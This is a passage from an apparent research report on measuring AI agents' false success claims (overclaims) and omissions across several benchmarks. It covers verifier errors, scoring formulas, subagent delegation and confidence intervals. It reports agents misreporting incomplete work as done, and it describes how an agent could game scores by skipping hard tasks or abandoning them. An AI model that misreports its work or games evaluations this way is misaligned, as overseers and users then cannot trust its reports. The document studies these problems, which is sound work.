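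Researchers could apply the design of *Variation in Verification* to agents by saving the final state of each failed attempt and asking both agents to report on it. If both agents overclaimed more about the stronger agent's failed attempts, its failures would be harder to spot. If the stronger agent overclaimed more than the weaker one about both agents' failed attempts, the difference would come from how it reports.

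### Requiring agents to use subagents

An experiment with OverclaimBench, the file-review benchmark, shows how the set of failures can change even when the models and tasks stay the same. Smyth and colleagues tested three Claude and three GPT models in 1,200 additional runs. They instructed the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents (copies of an agent that each handle part of the work) in half of the runs, and prohibited it from doing so in the other half. Each model made 20 runs per scenario under each instruction, and the prompts were otherwise identical. The agents always complied.

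The counts below are calculated from the percentages Smyth and colleagues published for each model. As in the main experiment, "misleading" covers explicit overclaims and omissions.

| | Claude, prohibited | Claude, required | GPT, prohibited | GPT, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Complete | 141 | 215 | 117 | 190 |
| Admission | 56 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Omission | 0 | 18 | 69 | 67 |
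| Explicit overclaim | 103 | 57 | 104 | 41 |
| Misleading, % of incomplete runs | 64.8 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| Misleading, % of all runs | 34.3 | 25.0 | 57.7 | 36.0 |

For the Claude models, delegation raised the share of incomplete runs that were misleading from 65% to 88%, but lowered the share of all runs that were misleading from 34% to 25%. Across all six models, the misleading share of incomplete runs rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and the misleading share of all runs fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. The number of misleading runs fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 5, where it rose from 45 to 48 out of 100.

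For the Claude models, we can separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of the change in reporting. These models had 159 incomplete runs without subagents and 85 with them. If the share of incomplete runs with misleading reviews had stayed at 64.8%, the number of misleading reviews would have fallen from 103 to 55. But the share rose, which added 20 misleading reviews and brought the total to 75. Better coverage therefore prevented more than twice as many misleading reviews as the change in reporting added.

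The reviews were also more useful to users, as the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6% across the six models. A company choosing between the two instructions for work like this should therefore require delegation, even though the agents would then be less likely to admit the gaps in an incomplete review.

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage "but do not improve honesty". The figures support this, but they do not establish that delegation made the Claude models less honest. The share of incomplete runs with an explicit overclaim hardly changed, from 64.8% without subagents to 67.1% with them. Almost all the increase in misleading reports came from omissions, which rose from 0 to 18, while admissions fell from 56 to 10.

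One explanation is that delegation completed mainly the reviews that agents would otherwise have admitted were partial. An agent working alone may read only the most important files and say so. An agent with subagents can assign every file to one of them, and may not know about any gaps that remain. If delegation had completed 46 of the 56 reviews with an admission and 28 of the 103 misleading ones, the result would be the observed 10 admissions and 75 misleading reviews, without any agent becoming less candid. The split between omissions and explicit overclaims would still have needed to change.

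The runs that were still incomplete missed a smaller share of the files. Complete runs miss no files, so dividing the average share of missed files across all runs by the share of incomplete runs gives the average share missed in an incomplete run. For the Claude models, this fell from about 30% to 11%. A lead agent could easily overlook a few files that a subagent skipped, especially if the subagent reported that it had read everything. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

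Smaller gaps may not fully explain why admissions were so much rarer, because the size of the gap seems to have made little difference in the main experiment. Agents there could choose whether to delegate, and those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Researchers could test this by comparing runs with similar gaps in the same scenario, and by recording whether the subagents had told the lead agent about the files they skipped.

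In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 chose whether to delegate, without an assigned instruction. When they delegated, 24 of their 43 incomplete reviews (56%) contained an explicit overclaim, compared with 63 of 85 (74%) when they worked alone. In the controlled experiment, the same models overclaimed in 66% of incomplete reviews with subagents and 63% without. The apparent improvement of 18 percentage points in the main experiment may reflect the kinds of review they chose to delegate, since they delegated more in some scenarios than in others.

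## Single scores for the whole table

Leaderboards and training runs usually need one number per agent, so researchers often combine the four counts into a single score. The formulas below use the same letters as before: *S* for confirmed success claims, *O* for overclaims, *U* for underclaims, *H* for honest failures and *N* for all attempts. They assume a table with only two report columns, so every attempt without a success claim counts as a report of "not done".

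| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*S* + *H*) / *N* | Whether the errors are overclaims or underclaims |
| F1 | 2*S* / (2*S* + *O* + *U*) | Honest failures |
| Youden's J | *S* / (*S* + *U*) − *O* / (*O* + *H*) | How often the agent succeeds |
| Matthews correlation | (*SH* − *OU*) / √((*S* + *O*)(*S* + *U*)(*O* + *H*)(*U* + *H*)) | What each kind of error costs |
| Cost-weighted points per 100 attempts | 100 × (*S* + *U* − *aO* − *bU*) / *N* | Differences in harm between errors of the same kind |

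F1 is the harmonic mean of claim precision and recall, where recall is the share of successes that the agent claims. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls F1 unsuitable for most contexts. Youden's J is recall minus the overclaim rate, so it is 0 for any agent whose reports don't depend on the result.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between report and verdict, each coded as 0 or 1. It combines J with a second difference, claim precision minus the pass rate of attempts without a claim. When both differences are positive, the correlation is the square root of their product.

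In the cost-weighted score, each completed task adds one point, each overclaim subtracts *a* points and each underclaim subtracts *b*. The examples here use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so an overclaim cancels the point from one completed task and an underclaim cancels half of it.

### The two desktop agents

The middle column of this table shows a hypothetical agent that does the same work as Kumar and colleagues' stronger desktop agent but always claims success.

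| | Stronger agent | Same work, success always claimed | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 80.3% | 62.6% |
| F1 | 86.0% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Youden's J | 0.02 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.03 | undefined | 0.35 |
| Cost-weighted points | 59.4 | 60.7 | −3.7 |

The stronger agent scores well above the weaker one on accuracy and F1 but below it on J and the Matthews correlation. Its accuracy and F1 are high mainly because it completes most of its tasks. It would score higher on both if it simply reported "done" after every attempt.

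The agent scores close to one that always claims success, and the comparison depends on the gate's 20 correct refusals, which the formulas count as underclaims. Without the 27 impossible tasks, the agent's accuracy is 82.0%, against 80.8% for always claiming success, and its F1 is 89.9%, against 89.4%. J rises to 0.10 and the Matthews correlation to 0.23, although only ten of the remaining attempts lack a success claim.

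The weaker agent failed 248 of its 361 attempts, so reporting failure every time would have raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 68.7%.

J can also rank systems differently from the likelihood ratio, which divides recall by the overclaim rate instead of subtracting the overclaim rate from recall. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study of mechanical parts, the separate checker had the higher likelihood ratio (13.3 against 7.0), but requiring measurements gave the higher J (0.86 against 0.82). The checker let through a smaller share of bad parts but also held back 11 good ones, and the second difference had the larger effect on J.

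Scores based on stated confidence can hide the same weakness. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rates 15 agents on how well their confidence predicts success. The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, has the third-highest overall predictability score, 0.81. But its score for discrimination, the ability to tell its successes from its failures, is only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

For all 15 agents on the tracker, the overall predictability score matches the value in the Brier score column. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result. If the column shows one minus that score, an agent that succeeded 80% of the time and always stated 80% confidence would get 0.84, which ties the highest score on the tracker, even though its stated confidence would be the same for successes and failures. The tracker also publishes calibration and discrimination separately.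 According to its analysis, calibration has improved in recent models while discrimination has stagnated.

### Reports on Lean proofs

*AutoformBench*, the benchmark of proofs in the Lean language, is the clearest case of agents reporting accurately. Arnal and colleagues recorded 2,969 final reports from nine models. Of these, 2,959 (99.7%) matched the grader's verdict, and the other ten were overclaims.

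Accuracy counts successes as well as failures, so it does not show how often the models admitted failure. Of the models' 3,069 submissions, 1,369 failed, so the ten overclaims are 0.73% of the failures. Of these submissions, 100 have no recorded report. If all 100 failed, the rate among failures with a report is 10 out of 1,269, or 0.79%.

Claude Fable 5 accounts for 98 of the 100 missing reports. All 243 of its recorded reports were correct, but it failed 160 tasks, so its overclaim rate could in principle be as high as 61% if the missing reports were included. For all nine models together, the upper limit is 8.0%.

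The rate is low largely because the agents could use a proof checker. An agent could overclaim only by ignoring the compiler's output, not running the compiler, or submitting a proof that compiled but broke one of the grader's additional rules, for example by altering the theorem or using a forbidden assumption.

Arnal and colleagues also ran two of the models on 72 problems with some of the tools removed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 problems with every tool, 4 when it could not run Lean, and 1 when it also lacked the search tool for Lean's mathematical library. The agents could still submit reports without these tools, so comparing the reports with the verdicts would show how well they judge proofs they cannot compile. Removing the tools could make a large difference to the reports' accuracy, since agents that never saw their mechanical parts claimed success on 98% of their failures.

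A visible test helps only if the agent uses it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own work with those of a separate judge. The judge's false acceptance rate was 0.44 when the measure of success was hidden and 0 when the specification was visible. The agents' own rate was still 0.50 with the specification visible, because they didn't check their claims against it. These figures are averages over only three repetitions.

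### When a claim is worth making

An agent that has finished working can choose its report by comparing the expected cost of each option. Let π be the chance that the work is correct. A success claim is false with probability 1 − π and then costs *a*. A declared failure is needless with probability π and then costs *b*. The claim is cheaper on average when

(1 − π) × *a* < π × *b*, which is the same as π > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

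Suppose an airline loses $20 in complaints and repairs when its agent falsely says a refund went through, and $10 when the agent needlessly reports failure, because an employee has to check the booking. The break-even chance that the refund succeeded is 20/30, or 67%. At a 60% chance, claiming success costs $8 on average and reporting failure costs $6, so the agent should report failure. At 80%, claiming success costs $4 and reporting failure costs $8, so it should claim success. If a false claim of success cost $90, the break-even chance would rise to 90%.

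A user deciding whether to rely on the reports can use the same threshold. Treating claimed and unclaimed attempts differently helps only if the threshold lies between their pass rates. If the threshold is below both rates, even unclaimed attempts are safe enough to accept, and if it is above both, even claimed attempts are too risky.

The stronger desktop agent's unclaimed attempts passed 76.7% of the time and its claimed attempts 80.7%, a range of four percentage points. The weaker agent's range runs from 11.6% to 44.9%. A user with a threshold of 90% shouldn't accept either agent's work based on its report alone. GPT-6 Astra's range on the Lean proofs runs from 0% to 99.3%, so almost any user would benefit from relying on its reports.

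An evaluator can also state the threshold in the agent's instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs 9. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

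Researchers already train models with rewards of this form. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which sets the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. A fixed penalty gives only one operating point, so a model trained for a 50% threshold is poorly suited to a user who needs 90%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

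### What an agent gains by changing its habits

If a score determines an agent's ranking or training reward, the agent may improve the score in ways that don't help the user. Suppose 50 of the invented agent's 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. On the easy tasks, it makes 42 correct claims, 6 overclaims, 1 underclaim and 1 honest failure. On the hard tasks, it makes 15 correct claims, 12 overclaims, 2 underclaims and 21 honest failures. The table shows how its scores would change if it behaved differently.

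| Habit | Success rate | Accuracy | F1 | J | Matthews | Cost-weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as now | 60% | 79% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 40.5 |
| Always claims success | 60% | 60% | 75% | 0 | undefined | 20 |
| Never claims success | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 | undefined | 30 |
| Claims success only on easy tasks | 60% | 76% | 78% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 45 |
| Skips the hard tasks and reports failure | 43% | 93% | 92% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 36.5 |

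Claiming success every time lowers all the scores here because the agent's reports contain useful information. It would raise accuracy and F1 for an agent with a high success rate and uninformative reports, such as the stronger desktop agent. It also gives perfect recall, so recall alone is a poor basis for ranking agents.

Never claiming success reduces the overclaim rate and the joint overclaim rate to zero. It also raises accuracy for an agent that fails most of its tasks and can't distinguish its failures from its successes, but it gives an F1 of zero.

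Claiming success only on easy tasks raises claim precision from 76% to 87.5% and raises J. Accuracy and F1 fall because the agent withholds 15 correct claims to avoid 12 false ones. The cost-weighted score rises because only 56% of the agent's claims on hard tasks are correct, below the 67% break-even point set by the score's weights. A user who weighs errors this way would want the agent to withhold those claims.

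The last row is the most worrying. The agent no longer attempts the hard tasks and truthfully reports that it has not completed them. Accuracy, F1, J and the Matthews correlation all rise sharply, although the user gets 17 fewer completed tasks. An agent that did no work and always said so would have an accuracy of 100%.

The cost-weighted score is in that row because it gives a point for each completed task, whether or not the agent claims it. As long as *b* is no more than 1, an agent that tries and then reports failure can't score below one that does nothing. The points-and-penalties reward used for answering questions lacks this protection, because a completed task that the agent doesn't claim earns zero, the same as an untouched one.

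*AutoformBench* gives a real example of the last row. Arnal and colleagues found early on that agents sometimes gave up after using only a small part of their budget of $200 per problem. They therefore had the harness reject most reports of failure made before the agent had spent 10% of the budget, with a message that began "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet."

The harness sent agents back to work in 835 runs, and 118 of these later produced a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of its 13 such runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none of its 134.

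If the harness had accepted the first report each time, those 118 reports of failure would have matched the verdict. The self-reports would have been at least as accurate, even though there would have been 1,582 valid proofs instead of 1,700.

The rule also let agents benefit from a false report, because reporting success ended the run immediately. But at most 10 of the 717 runs that were sent back and still failed ended in a recorded false claim. An agent that had just been told to keep working could easily have found out that the compiler rejected its proof, so this low count is weaker evidence about tasks where nothing contradicts a false claim.

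### Scores for answering questions

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem, because a model can answer or admit that it doesn't know. They have three main outcomes instead of four: right, wrong and not attempted. They have no equivalent of an underclaim, because there is nothing to check when a model declines to answer.

Many older benchmarks count only right answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns none, so a model trained to maximise its score learns to guess.

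Some agent benchmarks create the same incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents can abandon a task they consider impossible. Abandoned tasks and documents with serious fabrications both score zero, so an agent loses nothing on the main score by submitting a document it doubts. The separate count of hallucinations per task excludes abandoned tasks, so an agent could improve that figure by abandoning the tasks where it would otherwise invent something.

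SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, counts abstentions separately. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used an F-score to combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They warned that this score still encourages guessing. Answering a question instead of abstaining raises the score on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 20%. They suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

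*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses that alternative with a penalty of 1. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

*AA-Omniscience* also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. This is the closest equivalent of the overclaim rate, and it ranks models differently from the index. In v1.1, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, a little over half of those it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination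 rate, 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as lowest at 1%. A model that knows little can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This combination can lower a model's score for answering more questions correctly.

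A model with roughly Fable's proportions might answer 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, answer 120 wrongly and decline 90. It would earn 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate of 57%, or 10.0 in total. If it learned the answers to all 90 questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 88%, but the 120 wrong answers would then be its only responses that weren't correct. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise to 100%, and its total would fall to 8.8. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers would rise from 67 to 76.

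## Errors in the verdicts, in the reading of claims and in small samples

A verifier that wrongly fails sound work can turn a true success claim into an apparent overclaim.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 950 are good. It claims success on all 950 and on 25 of the 50 bad ones, so its true overclaim rate is 50%. The verifier fails every bad attempt but wrongly fails 19 of the good ones (2%).

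| | True | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 69 |
| Overclaims | 25 | 44 |
| Overclaim rate | 50% | 63.8% |
| Joint overclaim rate | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Claim precision | 97.4% | 95.5% |

All 19 mistakes count as overclaims because the agent claims success on all its good work. They are a small share of the 975 success claims, so precision falls by only two percentage points. But they are a large addition to the 50 failures, so the overclaim rate rises by 14 points.

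The distortion is larger for stronger agents. If an agent with the same reporting habits had only 300 good attempts, the verifier would wrongly fail 6 of them, and the recorded overclaim rate would be 50.4% (356 of 706). The verifier can therefore make the stronger of two equally candid agents look less candid.

A verifier can also pass bad work. If it does so at random, the counts of claimed and unclaimed failures fall in the same proportion, and the overclaim rate stays at 50%. But a verifier may be most likely to pass bad work that looks finished, which the agent is also likely to claim is complete. It then counts some overclaims as correct claims, which lowers the measured rate.

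### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. For a verifier, sensitivity is the share of good work it passes and specificity is the share of bad work it fails:

true pass rate = (recorded pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

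To correct an overclaim rate, we apply the formula separately to attempts with and without a success claim. In the example, 931 of the 975 claimed attempts passed (95.5%). With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 1, the true pass rate is 97.4%, which gives 950 good attempts and 25 bad ones. None of the 25 unclaimed attempts passed, so all of them are bad too, and the corrected overclaim rate is 25 out of 50 bad attempts.

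This correction works perfectly only because the error rates are known. The corrected overclaim rate would be 38% if we assumed that the verifier wrongly failed 3% of good work, and 58% if we assumed 1%. Suppose a researcher checked 100 good attempts by hand and found that the verifier had failed two. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%. At 7%, the formula gives 1,001 good attempts among 975 claims, which is impossible. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point would require checking about 750 good attempts.

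Published corrections have had the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates on one dataset fell below zero because specificity was estimated from only three labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points because there were only 48 examples per condition for estimating the scorer's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

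The formula also assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on claimed and unclaimed work. That may be false if, for example, agents correctly claim success with unusual solutions that the verifier wrongly rejects. When there are few overclaims, checking each one by hand is often better. In the invented example, a researcher would need to review only 44 attempts to find all 19 mistakes.

### How often verifiers are wrong

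Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every attempt from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed. The agent had completed the task in 16 of the 150 attempts (10.7%), and another 7 (4.7%) involved broken tasks.

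A true claim could look like an overclaim only in the 16 completed attempts. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, so an agent that claimed to have completed it would still be wrong.

The checkers wrongly rejected completed work in 8 of 57 audited failures on OSWorld, 5 of 23 on WebArena and none of 24 on WorkArena, a test of office workflows. Dong and colleagues did not audit any passes, so their study doesn't measure how often the checkers accept bad work.

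If the OSWorld figure applied to Kumar and colleagues' stronger desktop agent, about 10 of its 71 failures would be successes. Assuming the agent had claimed success on all 10, its overclaim rate would fall only from 90% to 89%, because it claimed success on nearly all its failures. Its claim precision would rise from 81% to 84%. The true correction could be larger, because a strong agent succeeds more often, so wrongly rejected successes may make up a larger share of its recorded failures.

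Other audits found mistakes. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, found that its graders had wrongly failed 9 of 168 attempts. *Veritas* (2026) used prepared answers to test the official verifiers of several benchmarks. In Agents' Last Exam, the verifiers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as its judge, the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks. Because the answers were prepared, these results don't measure how often the verifiers go wrong on agents' actual work.

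Lyu and colleagues corrected several checks before running their robot benchmark. The original check for opening a laptop required a particular arm, although the instruction let the agent choose. Another check could have passed a robot that was still holding the bread above a skillet. The original simulator also recorded a success as soon as the robot met the goal. The revised benchmark requires most results to last until the end of the attempt, so a robot that stacks three bowls and then knocks them over now fails instead of passing.

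### An audit in both directions

Rodrigues and colleagues checked whether their grader of mechanical parts was too lenient or too strict. To find missed errors, they added checks on hole depth, the position of each bolt hole, the centre of mass and other properties, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass.

Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, in which the agent had claimed success on a valid but wrong part. This fits the idea that a lenient verifier mainly misses overclaims. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in these attempts. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a plate 8 mm thick with four holes only 5 mm deep.

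Extra checks can only turn passes into failures, so regrading couldn't show whether the grader was too strict. To test this, an engineer who co-wrote the paper judged 81 parts without seeing the verdicts. They included all 31 silent failures from the study's three main arrangements, 25 wrong parts that no agent had claimed and 25 randomly chosen passes.

The engineer agreed with the grader on 82.7% of the parts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64, below the study's target of 0.8. Ten of the 14 disagreements were about an L-shaped bracket whose specification allowed a base depth of either 40 or 48 mm. On the other tasks, the engineer disagreed with 4 of 62 verdicts, each time passing a part that the grader had failed.

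Three of those four parts were among the 18 silent failures outside the bracket task, which are separate from the 18 verdicts that changed in the regrading. If the engineer was right, the agents that wrote their code in one go had 20 silent failures instead of 22, and those that saw measurements first had 4 instead of 5. The audit provides less evidence about wrongly passed parts. The engineer overturned no passes outside the bracket task, but the sample contained at most 24 of them, so up to about 12% of such passes could be wrong.

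Rodrigues and colleagues also varied the tolerances, the amounts by which a dimension may differ from its specification. Halving them changed no verdicts, but cutting them to a quarter raised the number of silent failures from 22 to 33 for the one-go agents and from 5 to 17 for those that saw measurements. Doubling them turned only 2 of the original 22 one-go silent failures into passes, so most of the false claims concerned gross errors, such as a missing recess around a hole.

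### Passes that break procedure

A verifier can function as designed and still pass work that the user would reject. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as airline and retail agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 checked the transcripts for six kinds of problem, including breaking the company's rules, misstating them, inventing data and reporting actions the agent had not taken. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes had at least one such problem, depending on the model and the business.

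Excluding these successes reversed the order of two models on the retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded 68% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When a success also had to be free of all six problems, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged for violations and confirmed 94–95% of the flags for each model. This check supports the flags but can't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, so it was judging some of its own work.

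Whether these cases are overclaims depends on what the agent was supposed to do and what it claimed. An agent that issues the correct refund but misquotes the cancellation policy has still reported the refund truthfully. If it issues a refund that the policy forbids, the customer may be satisfied, but the company would not call the task complete. The six-part test gives both errors the same weight. If every pass had to meet that test, and Mistral had claimed success on every attempt that originally passed, 52 of every 100 retail attempts would move from confirmed claims to overclaims.

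### Reading the claims

Errors can also come from misreading the agent's claim. A true-or-false field needs no interpretation, but the closing messages in tau2-bench do. Advani sorted them with crude text patterns. The patterns for completion claims include the bare words "has been", so they would match "your flight has been delayed". A message such as "I can't waive the fee, but your refund has been issued" matches the patterns for both completion claims and admissions, so it counts as ambiguous.

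To check the labels, a person read 200 failed attempts, half labelled as false successes and half as honest failures. The person agreed with 91.5% of the labels and considered the message ambiguous in 11 of the 17 disagreements. GPT-5 agreed with the person in 83.5% of cases.

The person confirmed 92 of the 100 sampled false successes. If the same share of all 616 is correct, the count would fall to about 567 and the overclaim rate from 35.6% to about 33%. The sample left out the 361 ambiguous messages. These make up about a fifth of all failures and could change the rate far more than the labelling errors.

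Advani also asked five language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. Each judge's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5. The highest score from any combination of model and prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. When given the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored 0.63.

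Advani attributes this to the judges' reliance on confident language. They rated failure as much more likely when the agent reported it than when the agent falsely reported success, although the agent had failed in both cases. But hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's result only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the wording of that message can't be the whole explanation.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of its flags were false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

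The judges in that study were older models, including GPT-4o. Newer judges have done better on tasks where they can compare the work with clear criteria or records. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested a judge of financial spreadsheets on 109 pairs of prepared examples, each pairing a sound example with one containing a deliberate error. The judge assessed every example three times. It wrongly failed sound examples in 1 of 327 assessments and missed errors in 11 of 327. The errors were unambiguous, so the judge may make more mistakes on agents' ordinary work.

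Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to compare coding agents' reports with the record of their work. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. With guidance on common kinds of false report, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

### Counting attempts or single statements

In Yang and colleagues' study, human annotators found at least one false or unsupported statement in 162 of 435 reports from real coding sessions (37.2%). The published results for the detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 statements used to test it, or 21%, were false or unsupported.

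These reports contained about six statements each. If the false statements had been spread at random, about three-quarters of the reports would have contained at least one. The actual share was about half that because false statements tended to occur in the same reports. Of the 162 reports with a false statement, 100 had two or more.

The 37% and 21% figures are not overclaim rates, because both cover successful as well as failed work. They also depend on how agents write. A long report has more chances to contain an error, and an agent could lower its share of false statements by adding trivial true ones.

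One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong online repository, so the requested change had not arrived. Counting by attempt gives one overclaim, while counting by statement gives one false statement among several true ones, even though the false one matters most to the user.

Counting statements can also reveal errors that the two-by-two table misses. Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 false or unsupported statements that agents had admitted to when users challenged them. Of these, 235 (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. Most of the others gave a wrong number, attributed a result to the wrong file or version, or offered an unsupported explanation. These other errors can all occur in a task that succeeds.

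### Confidence intervals

In the robot benchmark, GPT-6 Astra overclaimed on 3 of its 20 failures and Claude Opus 5, in the reference harness, on 13 of 38. The rates are 15% and 34%, but such small samples leave a wide range of plausible values. A Wilson interval estimates this range. For *k* overclaims in *n* failures, with *h* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*h* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

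This gives 5% to 36% for Astra and 21% to 50% for Opus. The simpler textbook formula, *h* ± *z*√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*), would put Astra's lower limit below zero.

Combining the two intervals puts Opus's overclaim rate anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than Astra's to 38 points higher, so the data don't establish which agent is more likely to report a failure as a success. The difference in joint rates is clearer. Astra overclaimed in 3 of 75 attempts and Opus in 13 of 75, which puts Opus's joint rate between 3 and 24 points higher. The evidence that Opus makes more false claims overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more likely to misreport a given failure.

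### Repeated attempts at the same task

These intervals treat every attempt as independent, but each agent tried the same 25 tasks three times. Astra failed three of the tasks on every attempt, which accounts for 9 of its 20 failures. Its failures cover at most 14 different tasks, so they provide less information than failures on 20 different tasks would.

In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, one-go agents had 22 silent failures in 156 attempts (14.1%, Wilson interval 9.5% to 20.4%). But the attempts covered only 13 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and two tasks produced 19 of the 31 silent failures across all three arrangements.

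To allow for this, the researchers used a cluster bootstrap. It draws 13 tasks at random from the original 13, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts at each chosen task together. It then recalculates the rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates ran from 5.8% to 24.4%, an interval 1.7 times as wide as the first. The 156 attempts therefore gave only about as much precision as 54 independent ones. Even the wider interval is rough, because it is based on only 13 tasks.

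More attempts at the same tasks would give a better estimate of how the agents behave on those tasks, but researchers need more tasks to learn how the agents behave on others.

Using the same tasks for every agent helps with comparisons, since a difficult task affects both sides. The silent-failure rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for the one-go agents than for the agents that saw measurements first. The cluster bootstrap interval for this difference was 3.8 to 19.2 points, so the difference is clear even though each rate is uncertain.

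### When failures become rare

The overclaim rate becomes harder to measure as agents improve, because only failures count towards it. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a hypothetical agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts, claims all its successes and overclaims on half its failures.

| Failures | Overclaims | Interval for overclaim rate | Interval for claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
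| 500 | 250 | 46% to 54% | 63% to 70% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% | 96% to 98% |
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% | 98.8% to 99.8% |

As failures become rarer, estimates of the overclaim rate become less certain and estimates of claim precision become more certain. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 100 failures would take about 10,000 attempts.

Verifier errors distort the overclaim rate most in the same situation. If the verifier wrongly fails 2% of the good work in the last row, it adds about 20 apparent overclaims to the 5 real ones, and the recorded rate rises from 50% to 83%. Running more attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Reviewing the roughly 25 recorded overclaims by hand would correct the rate.
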